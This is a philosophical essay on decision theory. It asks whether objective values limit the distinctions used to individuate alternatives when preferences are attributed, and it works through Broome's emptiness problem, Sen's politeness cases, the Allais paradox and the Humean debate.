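# Whether Objective Values Constrain the Distinctions Used in Attributing Preferences

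## What it means to attribute preferences to a person

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. People attribute preferences to each other to explain what someone did or to predict what she will do next, and economists and decision theorists do the same more formally. Every such attribution depends on a view about which differences between the options count. The philosophers Susan Hurley, John Broome and David Lewis, whose arguments shaped the debate, disagree about what limits that view. The limit might come from what is good, from what human beings are like, from what the person herself cares about, or only from the need for a tidy account that matches what she does.

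Ruth and a guest sit down to a bowl with two apples in it, a large one on the right and a small one on the left. Ruth reaches first and takes the small one. She may find small apples tastier, think it rude to take the larger apple while someone else is waiting, or simply want whatever is on the left. Each explanation fully accounts for her choice, and they differ only in what they imply about other choices. If she wants whatever is on the left, she will take the large apple when the two are swapped. If she was being polite, she may well take the large apple when the guest is gone.

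Suppose the guest goes home, and the next day Ruth, alone with a similar bowl, takes the large apple. Two observers who saw both choices may still disagree about whether her preference reversed. An observer who describes her options as "small apple" and "large apple" will report a reversal. An observer who also includes whether the guest is present will count four options instead of two and find no reversal, because choosing between the apples in company is a different comparison from choosing between them alone, and Ruth can prefer the small apple in the first and the large one in the second.

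We need some terms to describe what separates them. An *alternative* is something a person can choose or prefer, under a given description. A *distinction* is a difference that someone uses to treat two things as separate alternatives, as the second observer uses the presence of the guest. *Individuation* is the rule or practice for deciding when two descriptions pick out the same alternative, and *redescription* means splitting an alternative into several by adding a distinction. A distinction is *eligible* if an interpreter may use it in attributing preferences, and this definition leaves open why the interpreter may use it. Few people would object to using the presence of the guest. Using "eaten on a Tuesday" would remove Ruth's apparent reversal just as well, but it seems illegitimate, and it is surprisingly hard to say why.

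### Preferences that hang together

The reversal matters because decision theorists hold that a rational person's preferences must fit together. They express this in *coherence axioms*, formal conditions on whole sets of preferences. Under the best known, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Another, independence, concerns gambles. If two gambles depend on the same coin toss and give the same prize on tails, a person's preference between them should depend only on what they give on heads, and should not change if a different shared prize replaces the old one. Suppose Ruth prefers a gamble that gives an apple on heads to one that gives a pear on heads when both give a plum on tails. She should still prefer the apple gamble when both give nothing on tails.

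No one can be shown to violate either condition until somebody has said which alternatives are the same. Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of essays, compares this with measuring length. Anyone who measures length assumes that "longer than" is transitive, but the assumption has no empirical content until there is some operation for telling which of two objects is longer. Once there is one, a single failure of transitivity would refute the whole theory of measurement. Preferences are harder to test because an interpreter can't point to the things being compared, as a surveyor can point to rods, and still has to work out what they are. Davidson regards this as a fatal drawback in standard decision theory for his purposes, because its practitioners start from preferences between propositions and assume that they can tell which propositions those are.

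How much one relies on the axioms depends on one's view of practical reason. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of followers of David Hume. Both hold that no single preference is irrational, not even Hume's own example of preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. *Extreme Humeans* accept no further constraint, while *moderate Humeans* hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans accept a constraint linking means to ends: if you prefer what A brings about to what B brings about, and care nothing for the actions themselves, you may not prefer B to A. They also accept consistency constraints such as transitivity. Their position is attractive because it criticises muddled preferences without telling anyone what to want. But it depends on transitivity excluding some combinations of preferences,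 and Broome argues that transitivity excludes none if every distinction is eligible.

### Choices and states of mind

"Preference" can mean a record of choice or a state of mind. A record of Ruth's choices lists what she took, from which bowl and when. Some theorists extend the record to include her dispositions, that is, what she would take from bowls nobody has offered her. A preference understood as a state of mind is something in Ruth that helps to explain the record.

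The second conception has more than one version. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, examines Richard Bradley's proposal that a preference is a judgement, all things considered, that one prospect is more desirable than another. Bradley contrasts this with a more permissive reading, which lets an observer ascribe desires to a person wherever something in her plays the causal role of desire, even if she never formed a conscious judgement. He also objects to identifying preferences with dispositions to choose, arguing that rational conditions such as consistency apply only to judgements and other mental states, not to choices. Thoma rejects the judgement view too. She proposes that a preference tracks how desirable a prospect is in light of all the agent's relevant attitudes, so an agent can have a preference that she has never worked out, or has worked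 out wrongly.

These readings affect which distinctions count. If a preference is only an entry in a record, choosing between the descriptions "small apple" and "small apple in company" is little more than a choice about how to keep the record. If a preference is a state of mind, as Davidson and Lewis both hold, a description of it can be right or wrong. If it must be a conscious judgement, there is a strong case for letting Ruth's own description of the comparison settle the matter. That case is weaker on the more permissive readings, since people can misdescribe what moves them.

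### The interpreter's task

An *interpretation* is an assignment of beliefs and preferences to a person that is meant to make sense of what the person does. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) posed the problem of finding one for a man, Karl, about whom we know every physical fact, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his parts are doing, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means, none of which we know yet.

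The data Lewis starts from include the paths Karl's fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not that he signs a cheque, because signing a cheque already involves intentions. Likewise, the data include that Ruth's hand closed on the apple to the left, but "she declined the larger apple" is an interpretation that already uses distinctions.

Among the principles that Lewis offers for solving the problem, two bear on Karl's attitudes directly. By the first, Rationalization, the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does; in decision-theoretic terms, his behaviour should have the highest expected utility open to him, where expected utility means the value of the possible results weighted by how likely he thinks them. By the second, charity, they should also be the beliefs and desires he ought to have, by the interpreter's lights and with allowances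 for his history. Rationalization alone leaves a great deal of slack, because an interpreter can trade belief against desire. Two explanations of Ruth's choice show how:

- She wants the sweeter apple and believes that the small one is sweeter.
- She wants the sourer apple and believes that the small one is sourer.

Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants a view into the next valley. K1 is the easier mountain but may not offer the view, while K2 is harder and certainly does. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and not see it, and climbing K2 falls in between. Score the best outcome 1, the worst 0 and K2 some number *u*, and let *p* be the climber's confidence that K1 has the view. The expected value of K1 is then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so choosing K1 shows only that *p* is at least as great as *u*. Davidson supposes that K2 lies exactly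 midway, in which case the choice shows that the climber thinks success at least as likely as failure. Without that assumption, K1 could be the choice of a hopeful climber with *p* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, or of a doubtful one who dreads the harder climb, with *p* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.2.

Frank Ramsey, whose theory Davidson took as a model, showed how an interpreter can use more of Ruth's choices to separate how likely she thinks events are from how much she values outcomes. The interpreter first finds an event that Ruth thinks exactly as likely as not. The sign is that she prefers an apple to a pear, but doesn't care whether she gets the apple if the event happens and the pear if it doesn't, or the other way round. Her choices among gambles on that event then give a scale for her values, which the interpreter can use to work out how likely she thinks all other events are. This method works only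 if an apple that comes with the event is the same alternative, for her, as an apple that comes without it. If the event is rain, and Ruth likes apples better in the sun, her indifference between the gambles is no longer a sign of even odds. The standard way out of the trade-off between beliefs and values therefore relies on a decision about which alternatives to count as the same.

Davidson tries to assume less. His interpreter starts with evidence about which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without understanding either sentence. From patterns in these preferences, the interpreter first identifies the words that function as "not" and "and", then works out how firmly the person believes each sentence and how much she wants it to be true. The interpreter works out what sentences mean from what causes her to believe them. If she becomes confident of a sentence when and only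 when it rains nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The interpreter has to work out her beliefs, desires and meanings together, because each constrains the others.

One measure of an interpretation is *fit*, its agreement with the person's actual and possible behaviour. Lewis later defined fit exactly, though he said the definition was oversimplified, and Edward Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* reconstructs it. Let *P* be a probability distribution over possible worlds (complete ways things might be), and let *U* score each world's desirability. *P* represents Karl's dispositions to form beliefs, and *U* represents his basic values. The pair fits Karl if, whatever evidence he might receive, he would then act in a way that maximizes expected *U*, calculated by updating *P* on that evidence. Fit has to cover possible behaviour because much of what people want and fear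 never shows in their actual behaviour. Elliott points out, for example, that Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town.

As Lewis insisted, very different interpretations can achieve this much fit. He therefore added a presumption in favour of reasonable beliefs and desires, and against contents that draw gerrymandered distinctions. Others would look to *simplicity*, measured by how few separate preferences, beliefs and distinctions an interpretation needs to achieve its fit. An interpreter who gives Ruth a new preference for every bowl she meets can match everything she has done, but he can't predict what she will do at the next bowl.

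### Truth, method and rationality

Three questions are easy to confuse: which attributions of preference are true and what makes them true, how an interpreter should arrive at them, and which preferences it is rational to have.

Lewis asks what makes attributions of preferences true. He says that Karl's case is not a real-life task of finding out, and that he uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" Davidson also denies that his sequence of steps describes how anyone actually comes to understand another person. The difference between what makes an attribution true and how people discover that it is true matters especially for simplicity. Simplicity may be an excellent guide for a real interpreter with little evidence, as it is for a detective, without being part of what makes it true that Ruth is polite.

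Whether an attribution is true is also a separate question from whether the attributed preference is rational, though the separation is less clean because Lewis and Davidson both think that nobody could have beliefs and desires without being rational to some degree. Elliott stresses that Lewis requires only a modest degree. People need to be rational enough to make sense, but they fall well short of the ideal that decision theorists describe. So a true attribution can report an irrational preference. Lewis gives a basic craving for a saucer of mud as an example of an unintelligible desire, and its unintelligibility is a reason against attributing it to anyone. Calling the craving irrational is a different criticism, which presupposes that somebody could have it.

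If objective value limits which distinctions we can use in attributing preferences, a distinction is eligible only when it marks a difference in what is good or worth caring about. If human nature sets the limit, the difference must be one that creatures with human needs and ways of living could care about. On a third view, the person's own concerns decide, so position in the bowl is eligible for Ruth if it matters to her. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) finds a similar view in standard decision theory, whose users assume that their description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot say whether the description was legitimate. The most permissive view rules out no distinction in advance and holds that the right ones are those that appear in the interpretation with the best combination of simplicity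 and fit.

An objective value, in the sense used here, is something good or worth caring about whether or not the person being interpreted cares about it. If courtesy to guests is worth something even when Ruth is indifferent to it, its value is objective. Such a value need not be moral, since the pleasure of a good apple might qualify. It can also depend on circumstances. Davidson remarks that everyone sane is a relativist to some extent, since it can be right to give a weapon to a man attacked by thieves and wrong to give the same weapon to a deranged man who intends to kill himself, and both judgements can be objectively correct. He also thinks that objective values need not be located anywhere. Properties in general, including weight and colour, have no location, and he sees no reason to require one for goodness.

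Davidson, however, uses a slightly different definition, on which a judgement is objective if its truth does not depend on who makes it. "Ruth wants whatever is on the left" is objective by that test, but it implies nothing about whether being on the left is worth wanting. Agreement does not show that something is valuable either, since an interpreter and Ruth could both value courtesy and both be wrong about it.

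## How finer descriptions make any choices consistent

Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice. When Maurice can stay at home or go to Rome, he stays at home. When he can go to Rome or go mountaineering, he goes to Rome. When he can go mountaineering or stay at home, he goes mountaineering. If these choices reveal his preferences, he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, a cycle that violates transitivity.

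Maurice has a defence. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, he explains that he doesn't want to look like a coward by turning down mountaineering to stay at home. He runs no such risk when the other option is Rome. He therefore counts two ways of staying at home, and his choices fit this ranking, from best to worst:

1. home, with Rome on offer
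2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, with mountaineering on offer

In each of his three choices, he took the higher of two neighbours on this list. The list isn't circular, because its first and last items are now different alternatives.

Splitting "Rome" instead of "home" also breaks the circle. The same paper describes Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her ranking, from best to worst, is Rome with mountaineering on offer, mountaineering, home, and Rome with home on offer. An observer who sees only the circle can infer that these people either have inconsistent preferences or draw some distinction he has missed, but he can't infer which distinction it is.

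Maurice's defence sounds reasonable, but if he may split "home" into different options depending on what else was on offer, it is hard to see what would stop anyone from splitting any option. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" He calls this the emptiness problem, meaning that if every distinction is eligible, transitivity no longer rules out any choices.

### Labelling every alternative with its menu

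Broome's worry is easy to prove correct when each choice is between two alternatives. Suppose a person has chosen one alternative from each of several two-item menus, where a menu is the set of alternatives on offer. Now add the menu to the description of each alternative on it, so that "home" becomes "home, from the menu of home and Rome". The proof then has three steps.

1. Each labelled alternative occurs in only one menu, because its label names that menu.
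2. In that menu the person either takes it or leaves it. No labelled alternative can therefore win one comparison and lose another.
3. A violation of transitivity needs an alternative in the middle, one that loses to something in one comparison and beats something else in another. By the second step there is none.

The choices never link into a chain, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C, so they can't form a circle. Transitivity holds, but only vacuously, because it applies only to such chains.

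These scattered comparisons can easily be extended to a full ranking. Decision theorists usually want preferences to be complete as well as transitive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness means that for any two alternatives, the person ranks at least one of them no higher than the other. To fill the gaps, we can give every labelled alternative that the person took a score of 1, and every one that she left a score of 0. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, and she took the item with the higher score from every menu.

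Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a general version of this construction that covers menus of any size and allows several items on a menu to be acceptable. They treat moral theories as rules that pick out the permissible options in each situation. Formally, such a rule is the same as a record of what someone would choose from each menu, so their proof also applies to choices.

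Once the interpreter attaches menu labels to the alternatives, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choice. With three alternatives there are three pairs, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Without labels, transitivity rules out the two that are cycles, one in each direction, and allows the other six. With four alternatives, it allows only 24 of the 64 patterns. With labels, it allows all 8 and all 64. If someone chooses differently from the same menu on Monday and on Tuesday, the interpreter can make those choices consistent by adding the date to the label.

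Dietrich and List object that a ranking made in this way only restates the original verdicts in another format and doesn't explain why any of them holds. They recommend keeping features of the situation out of the description of the options, so that the same option can occur in more than one situation. Otherwise nobody could ask whether an option that is permissible in one situation would still be permissible in another. This is good advice for someone building a theory, but it doesn't show that Maurice was wrong to distinguish two ways of staying at home.

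### When the finer description seems right

Theorists can't simply ban redescription, because the finer description sometimes seems to be the correct one, as in examples from the economist Amartya Sen (1993). In a version with fruit, a friend offers you two pieces and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. If your options are described only as fruit, you prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one.

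Few people would call you confused, because taking the big apple is greedy if it leaves your friend the small one, but not if it leaves an orange. If we treat these as two alternatives, your preferences no longer form a circle. You rank the big apple with the orange left for your friend first, then the orange, then the small apple, and last the big apple with the small one left for your friend. This ranking has the same structure as Maurice's.

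A man alone in his kitchen might make the same three choices from the same fruit, when no one else will eat what he leaves. He says sincerely that the other fruit in the bowl made no difference to him. An interpreter can still split "big apple" into separate options according to what lay beside it, and get the same four-item ranking. But here the split looks like an excuse, and most people would say that the man changed his mind or wasn't paying attention. The two rankings have the same form, so we can't use the axioms to tell the good redescription from the bad one.

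*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) explains Sen's example of a polite guest choosing a piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when the large one is not on offer. This violates a condition more basic than transitivity, that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it, so no ranking of the three pieces can produce both choices.

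Baccelli and Mongin mention two redescriptions that would remove the violation. One adds to the description of each piece what taking it would leave for the other guest. The other describes the pieces only by their rank in size, as "largest", "next to largest" and so on. If nobody else wanted cake, she might well take the largest piece on the first description, but she would have no reason to change her habit on the second.

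Menus can also affect choices because of what people learn from them. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, she decides not to go. She has nothing against tea, but she has learned from the longer menu what sort of house it is. Describing what she turned down as "tea at a house where there is cocaine" is natural and again removes the inconsistency.

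Sen offered these cases to show that purely formal conditions on choice can't be all there is to rationality, not to defend the axioms. He argued that we need to know what a person is trying to do before we can say whether her choices are consistent. His examples therefore raise problems both for banning menu-based distinctions, which would make the polite guest count as inconsistent, and for always allowing them, which would make the man in the kitchen count as consistent.

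### The same move with gambles

Finer descriptions can also make any choices consistent with independence, the condition on gambles. The best known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Allais, who published it in 1953. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, while the usual modern version has prizes of one million and five million dollars. Someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

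| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Option A gives one million for certain. Option B gives a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11% chance of one million, and option D gives a 10% chance of five million.

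Allais thought it reasonable to choose A and D. In the first choice, a certain million is worth keeping even if the risk of getting nothing by giving it up is small. In the second, you will probably get nothing whichever option you choose, and the difference between an 89% and a 90% chance of nothing is small compared with the difference in the prizes.

No assignment of utilities to the three amounts of money allows both choices to maximize expected utility. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Choosing A over B requires

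u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1),

which contradicts the result for the first choice. The table shows why. A and B agree on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. The only difference between the two choices is that the shared prize is a million in one and nothing in the other. By independence, that should not affect anyone's preference.

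Suppose, though, that nothing on ball 11 is worse under B than under D. A person who draws ball 11 after choosing B has passed up a sure million, and will kick herself. Describe that outcome as "nothing after passing up a sure million" and give it a utility of its own, −2. Let ordinary nothing have utility 0, one million 1 and five million 1.2. The sums are now:

- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99
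- C: 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.12

A beats B and D beats C, as Allais wanted. If the redescribed outcome had been treated as ordinary nothing, B would have scored 1.01 and beaten A. Any utility below −1 for the new outcome would have given the same rankings. These rankings don't violate independence, because it applies only when two choices differ just in a shared prize, and these choices now differ on ball 11 as well.

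Like Maurice's defence, this one has some psychology behind it, but the method works without any. We can label every outcome with the gamble it came from and the gamble that the person turned down, then assign a utility of 1 to every outcome of a gamble she chose and 0 to every outcome of one she rejected. Whatever the probabilities, each chosen gamble then has an expected utility of 1 and each rejected gamble has 0, so she maximizes expected utility no matter what she chooses.

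### What the axioms still exclude

In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky considered regret as an explanation of Allais's choices. In a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, he wrote that if there are no constraints on how to interpret the consequences of a choice, one can always make people's choices satisfy the axioms, but then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

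The descriptive half of the complaint concerns testing. An experimenter who watches people choose A and D has evidence against expected utility theory only if she may assume that getting nothing in B and getting nothing in D are the same outcome. A defender of the theory can always deny this. Howard Raiffa had already complained in 1968 that this flexibility had a drawback, since zero was no longer the same as zero. The normative half concerns advice, since telling Maurice to make his preferences transitive is pointless if he can comply by redescribing what he was going to do anyway.

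Any choices a person makes therefore satisfy transitivity and independence under some description of the alternatives. If every distinction is eligible, the axioms exclude no behaviour.

The axioms still exclude some states of mind. Maurice's new ranking commits him to preferring home with Rome on offer over mountaineering. No one could ever give him that choice, because when the alternative to home is mountaineering, Rome isn't on offer. He might still compare the two, and if he thought mountaineering was better, his preferences would be intransitive after all. So for anyone who takes preferences to be states of mind, the axioms still constrain preferences, but not in a way that shows up in what people choose.

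### Formal limits on redescription

If an interpreter fixes the alternatives in advance, mathematics limits which choices can count as consistent. Dietrich and List adapt a theorem from Marcel Richter (1971) that gives the exact conditions under which some relation of "at least as good as" can account for a person's choices. Suppose that for each item on today's menu, there is some menu containing that item from which the person would choose the medium slice of cake. Then the medium slice must be acceptable today as well. The polite guest fails this test because she takes the medium slice when the small and large slices are both available, but not when only the small one is. Maurice passes because the theorem allows the relation to be circular. Ruling him out requires the stronger conditions that guarantee transitivity.

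These limits disappear if the interpreter may include the whole menu in the description of each alternative. Dietrich and List get the same result in a framework that replaces rankings with lists of the properties that matter in each situation. If an admissible property can be as specific as "being this option in this situation", their framework fits every possible pattern of verdicts. They conclude that we must decide, at least provisionally, which properties are admissible before we ask whether a pattern fits. We can use their theorems to work out what follows from that decision, but not to make it.

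Baccelli and Mongin set a stricter test, requiring that a redescription follow from a general theory of the feature it mentions, and not just fix the one outcome that causes trouble. The regret story about Allais looks much weaker under this test, partly because it leaves out other cases of regret. Someone who chooses A and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed out on five million, so she should feel regret too. Someone who chooses D and draws ball 11 has also missed out on a million, since C would have paid it.

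In one well-known theory of regret, the chooser works out, for each ball, how much utility she lost by not having taken the other gamble, and picks the gamble whose worst loss is smallest. With the utilities above, her worst loss is 0.2 for A and 1 for B, so she picks A. Her worst losses for C and D are again 0.2 and 1, so she picks C, but Allais recommended D. A theory that compares gambles ball by ball in this way obeys independence, so it can't reproduce his choices.

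Disappointment explains the choices better. It depends on how the result compares with what the same gamble led the chooser to expect. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing under B. Baccelli and Mongin show that a theory built on this idea can yield A and D. But it does so by letting the prizes on balls 12 to 100 affect how bad it is to draw ball 11, which independence forbids. A defender of the independence axiom can still count the disappointment as part of the outcome, which is consistent but protects the axiom only by ensuring that it never applies.

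Baccelli and Mongin raise the same complaint about politeness. In the best worked-out model they examine, the norm removes the largest piece from every menu, and the consistency condition applies only to what is left. The condition then holds only because the medium slice is no longer permissible when it is the largest of two. They want the condition to help explain the polite choice, not merely be compatible with it. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of choice, but the guest's choices can be consistent even if the condition doesn't help explain them.

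They don't reject every redescription, and are more favourable to one that deals with the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about bets on an urn whose mix of colours is partly unknown. The theorist redescribes the uncertain events as well as the prizes, and arrives at a formula that implies the puzzling choices. Even that formula departs slightly from ordinary expected utility theory.

### Why the limit need not come from value

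The emptiness problem does not show that only differences in value may separate alternatives. The proof assumes that every distinction is eligible, and if we deny that assumption on any ground, the axioms exclude something. For example, we could adopt a flat rule that alternatives never differ just because the menu does. Under that rule "home" is a single alternative and Maurice is inconsistent, and we can conclude this without deciding whether avoiding a reputation for cowardice is worth anything. The rule is a bad one, because it also makes the polite guest inconsistent, but the axioms are not empty under it.

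A more attractive rule would let a menu count as part of an option's description only if the person cares about it. That rule would treat the guest as consistent and the man in the kitchen as inconsistent, again without any appeal to what is good. Someone who thinks the limit must come from value has to show that rules like this one fail. Broome argues that no rule available to a Humean will work, and Hurley uses the problem to argue for limits that come from human nature and value. Both arguments need further premises, and both must also assume that the axioms ought to constrain behaviour, which an extreme Humean denies.

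Rules based on what is rational or valuable have a separate problem with irrational preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects one such rule, which counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. We can imagine someone who irrationally prefers one of them anyway, and an interpreter who treats the two as the same could not describe her preference.

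## Must a distinction justify a preference, or only matter to the agent?

A good rule about distinctions should allow the polite guest's excuse but not the same excuse from the man alone in his kitchen. Broome thinks the cases differ in justification, because what is left for a friend can give you a reason to prefer one piece of fruit to another, while what else was in your own bowl can't. His critics reply that it is enough that the guest cares about what her friend gets.

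### Broome's two remedies

Broome suggests two ways to rule out distinctions that don't justify a preference. Under his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes count as different alternatives only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under *requirements of indifference*, alternatives may differ in any way, but rationality forbids preferring one to the other when nothing in the difference justifies a preference.

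Maurice can stay home after turning down Rome ("home-with-Rome") or after turning down mountaineering ("home-with-mountaineering"). Broome at first leaves open whether Maurice is rational, so we can suppose that looking like a coward does not justify a preference between the two. Under the principle of individuation, they are then a single alternative, home, and Maurice's preferences are circular. Under the requirement of indifference, they are two alternatives, which he ranks first and last. Transitivity therefore commits him to preferring home-with-Rome to home-with-mountaineering, which the requirement forbids. If looking like a coward does justify a preference, his preferences are not irrational under either remedy.

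In other cases too, the same people count as irrational under either remedy. Suppose nothing justifies a preference between *a* and *a′*, or between *b* and *b′*, and Ruth is indifferent within each pair, as the requirement demands. If she prefers *a* to *b*, and both her preference and her indifference are transitive, she must also prefer *a′* to *b′*. Her ranking doesn't depend on the unjustified differences, so we could have merged each pair from the start, as the principle of individuation requires.

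But suppose Ruth does like an apple better if it has lain next to a pear, though nothing about the pear justifies this preference. The principle of individuation prevents anyone from attributing the preference to her. Schwarz made the same complaint about a closely related rule. The requirement of indifference lets an interpreter attribute the preference to Ruth and then criticise it.

The principle of individuation limits the distinctions that an interpreter may use, whereas requirements of indifference limit what a person may rationally prefer. Requirements of indifference leave the interpreter free to use any distinction that fits the person, so they don't make value a limit on attribution. Anyone who wants to know what Ruth prefers, rather than what she should prefer, therefore has good reason to choose them.

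The principle of individuation also has a formal problem. One extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee arguably gives nobody a reason to prefer it, but a thousand extra grains may well do so. Suppose each cup in a series has one more grain than the cup before. If each cup is the same alternative as the next, the first is the same as the last, but under the principle the first and last are also different. A defender could avoid this contradiction by saying that even one grain justifies a very faint preference. Requirements of indifference would not lead to a contradiction, but they would be too strict, because the coffee drinker would have to be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

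### The argument against the moderate Humean

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome uses these remedies to argue that moderate Humeanism is unstable. His argument depends on a distinction between practical and non-practical preferences. A preference is practical if the person could face a choice between the two things. Maurice's preference for home-with-Rome over Rome is practical. His preference for home-with-Rome over mountaineering is non-practical, because nobody can offer him a choice between them.

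Hadrien Mamou reconstructs the argument in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*. With the part about practical preferences made explicit, it goes like this:

1. A rational person's preferences are transitive.
2. If every distinction is eligible and nothing else constrains preferences, transitivity excludes no pattern of practical preferences.
3. To exclude some patterns, we need either the principle of individuation or requirements of indifference.
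4. Either remedy rules out certain particular preferences, whatever else the person prefers. A Humean can't accept this, because she holds that no preference is irrational by itself.
5. A Humean must therefore accept, as Broome puts it, that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences".
6. Constraints that apply only through non-practical preferences are not enough to keep a moderate position going.
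7. So the moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

Step 6 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer home-with-Rome to mountaineering. If he doesn't, we can call him inconsistent without calling any single preference irrational. Why isn't that enough for a moderate Humean?

The constraint may still limit what a person can rationally choose, even though some set of non-practical preferences will fit any choices they make. The existence of such a set shows only that any pattern of choices could be rational for somebody, not that it is rational for everyone who displays it. Similarly, any two sentences can be consistent if the speaker uses a word in two senses, but a speaker who uses the word in only one sense can still contradict themselves.

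A better answer is that a Humean has trouble saying what a non-practical preference is, since no choice can reveal it. Maurice might discover his preference by asking himself whether it would be better to stay in after turning down Rome or to go up a mountain. But then his preference seems to follow a judgement about what is good, and the Humean wanted preferences to be independent of such judgements.

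Step 6 is the weakest part of the argument, and Broome's own later work suggests caution about it. His 2006 paper "Reasoning with preferences?", as summarised in *Publications to 5 July 2023* (Broome 2023), treats a preference as a kind of comparative desire and asks whether people can reason their way to one. He concludes that perhaps they can, but that such reasoning is hard to tell apart from reasoning about which thing is better, so the answer remains unclear. If a preference might be a desire, the Humean can say that Maurice's non-practical preferences are desires, which he discovers by imagining the alternatives and noticing which he wants more.

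### How much value the argument needs

Value becomes relevant at step 3, because both remedies rely on a difference that makes a preference rational. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this phrase has two meanings. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with the person's other attitudes, whatever they are. The guest's choices are rational in this sense because she follows a norm of politeness. In a thick sense, the attitudes themselves need justifying, so we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution.

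Baccelli and Mongin favour the thin sense. They would replace Broome's phrase with a clumsier one, under which a difference counts if we can postulate a preference across it and then find the choice rational given that preference. But we can postulate a preference across any difference, so this version excludes nothing. They accept a similar objection from James Dreier (1996). An observer may make someone's choices look consistent by crediting her with an unusual preference, but if she doesn't have it, the inconsistency may be real.

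Broome therefore needs the thick sense if the principle is to exclude anything. Baccelli and Mongin report that José Luis Bermúdez reads him this way and doubts that anyone can give the notion an independent grounding. The coherence axioms can't provide one, because we can't apply them until we know which alternatives are the same. Richard Bradley objects that a norm could settle which preferences belong in the principle without being a norm of rationality. Etiquette might determine which slice the guest should prefer, even if ignoring it would be rude rather than irrational.

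Even in the thick sense, justification does not imply objective value. Suppose a preference is justified if the person would keep it after careful, informed reflection. Maurice's dislike of looking like a coward might survive any such reflection even if looking like one is not bad. The step to objective value needs the further premise that only differences in what is good or worth caring about can justify a preference. Broome may find that premise attractive, but the seven steps do not establish it.

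The argument also needs very little justification, because a single forbidden preference is enough to refute Humeanism. Someone who thinks it irrational to prefer an apple merely because there was a pear on the menu is no longer a Humean, but she can hold this view without any theory of the good.

Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, gives value a larger role with a different argument. He asks what a preference would have to be for the coherence axioms to apply to it. If preferences were likings, they wouldn't need to be coherent, since you can enjoy a man's company for his wit and dislike it for his callousness without being irrational. If they were choices, they could change with the options available. In Wedgwood's example, adapted from Broome, a reasonable person is choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither seems better, but they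 don't seem equally good either, so she treats both as acceptable. She is then also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary, which is clearly better than the original army career but not clearly better than the church. She now accepts the better-paid army career and the church but rejects the original army career, so the added option alone has led her to choose the church over the original army career.

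Labelling each career with its menu would remove the problem, but Wedgwood argues that this is fatal for theorists who define utility through a *representation theorem*. Such a theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them with utilities and probabilities. Its proof requires the same outcome to appear in many different gambles, which an outcome labelled with its menu can't do.

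The remaining option is to interpret preferences as value judgements. Wedgwood interprets preferring A to B as expecting more goodness from A, where the expectation weights each possible degree of goodness by its probability. Preferences understood this way must be transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. But preference and utility then become redundant, because expected goodness fills their role in the theory. Wedgwood concludes that rational choice aims at expected goodness of a certain kind, and that we should give up the Humean picture.

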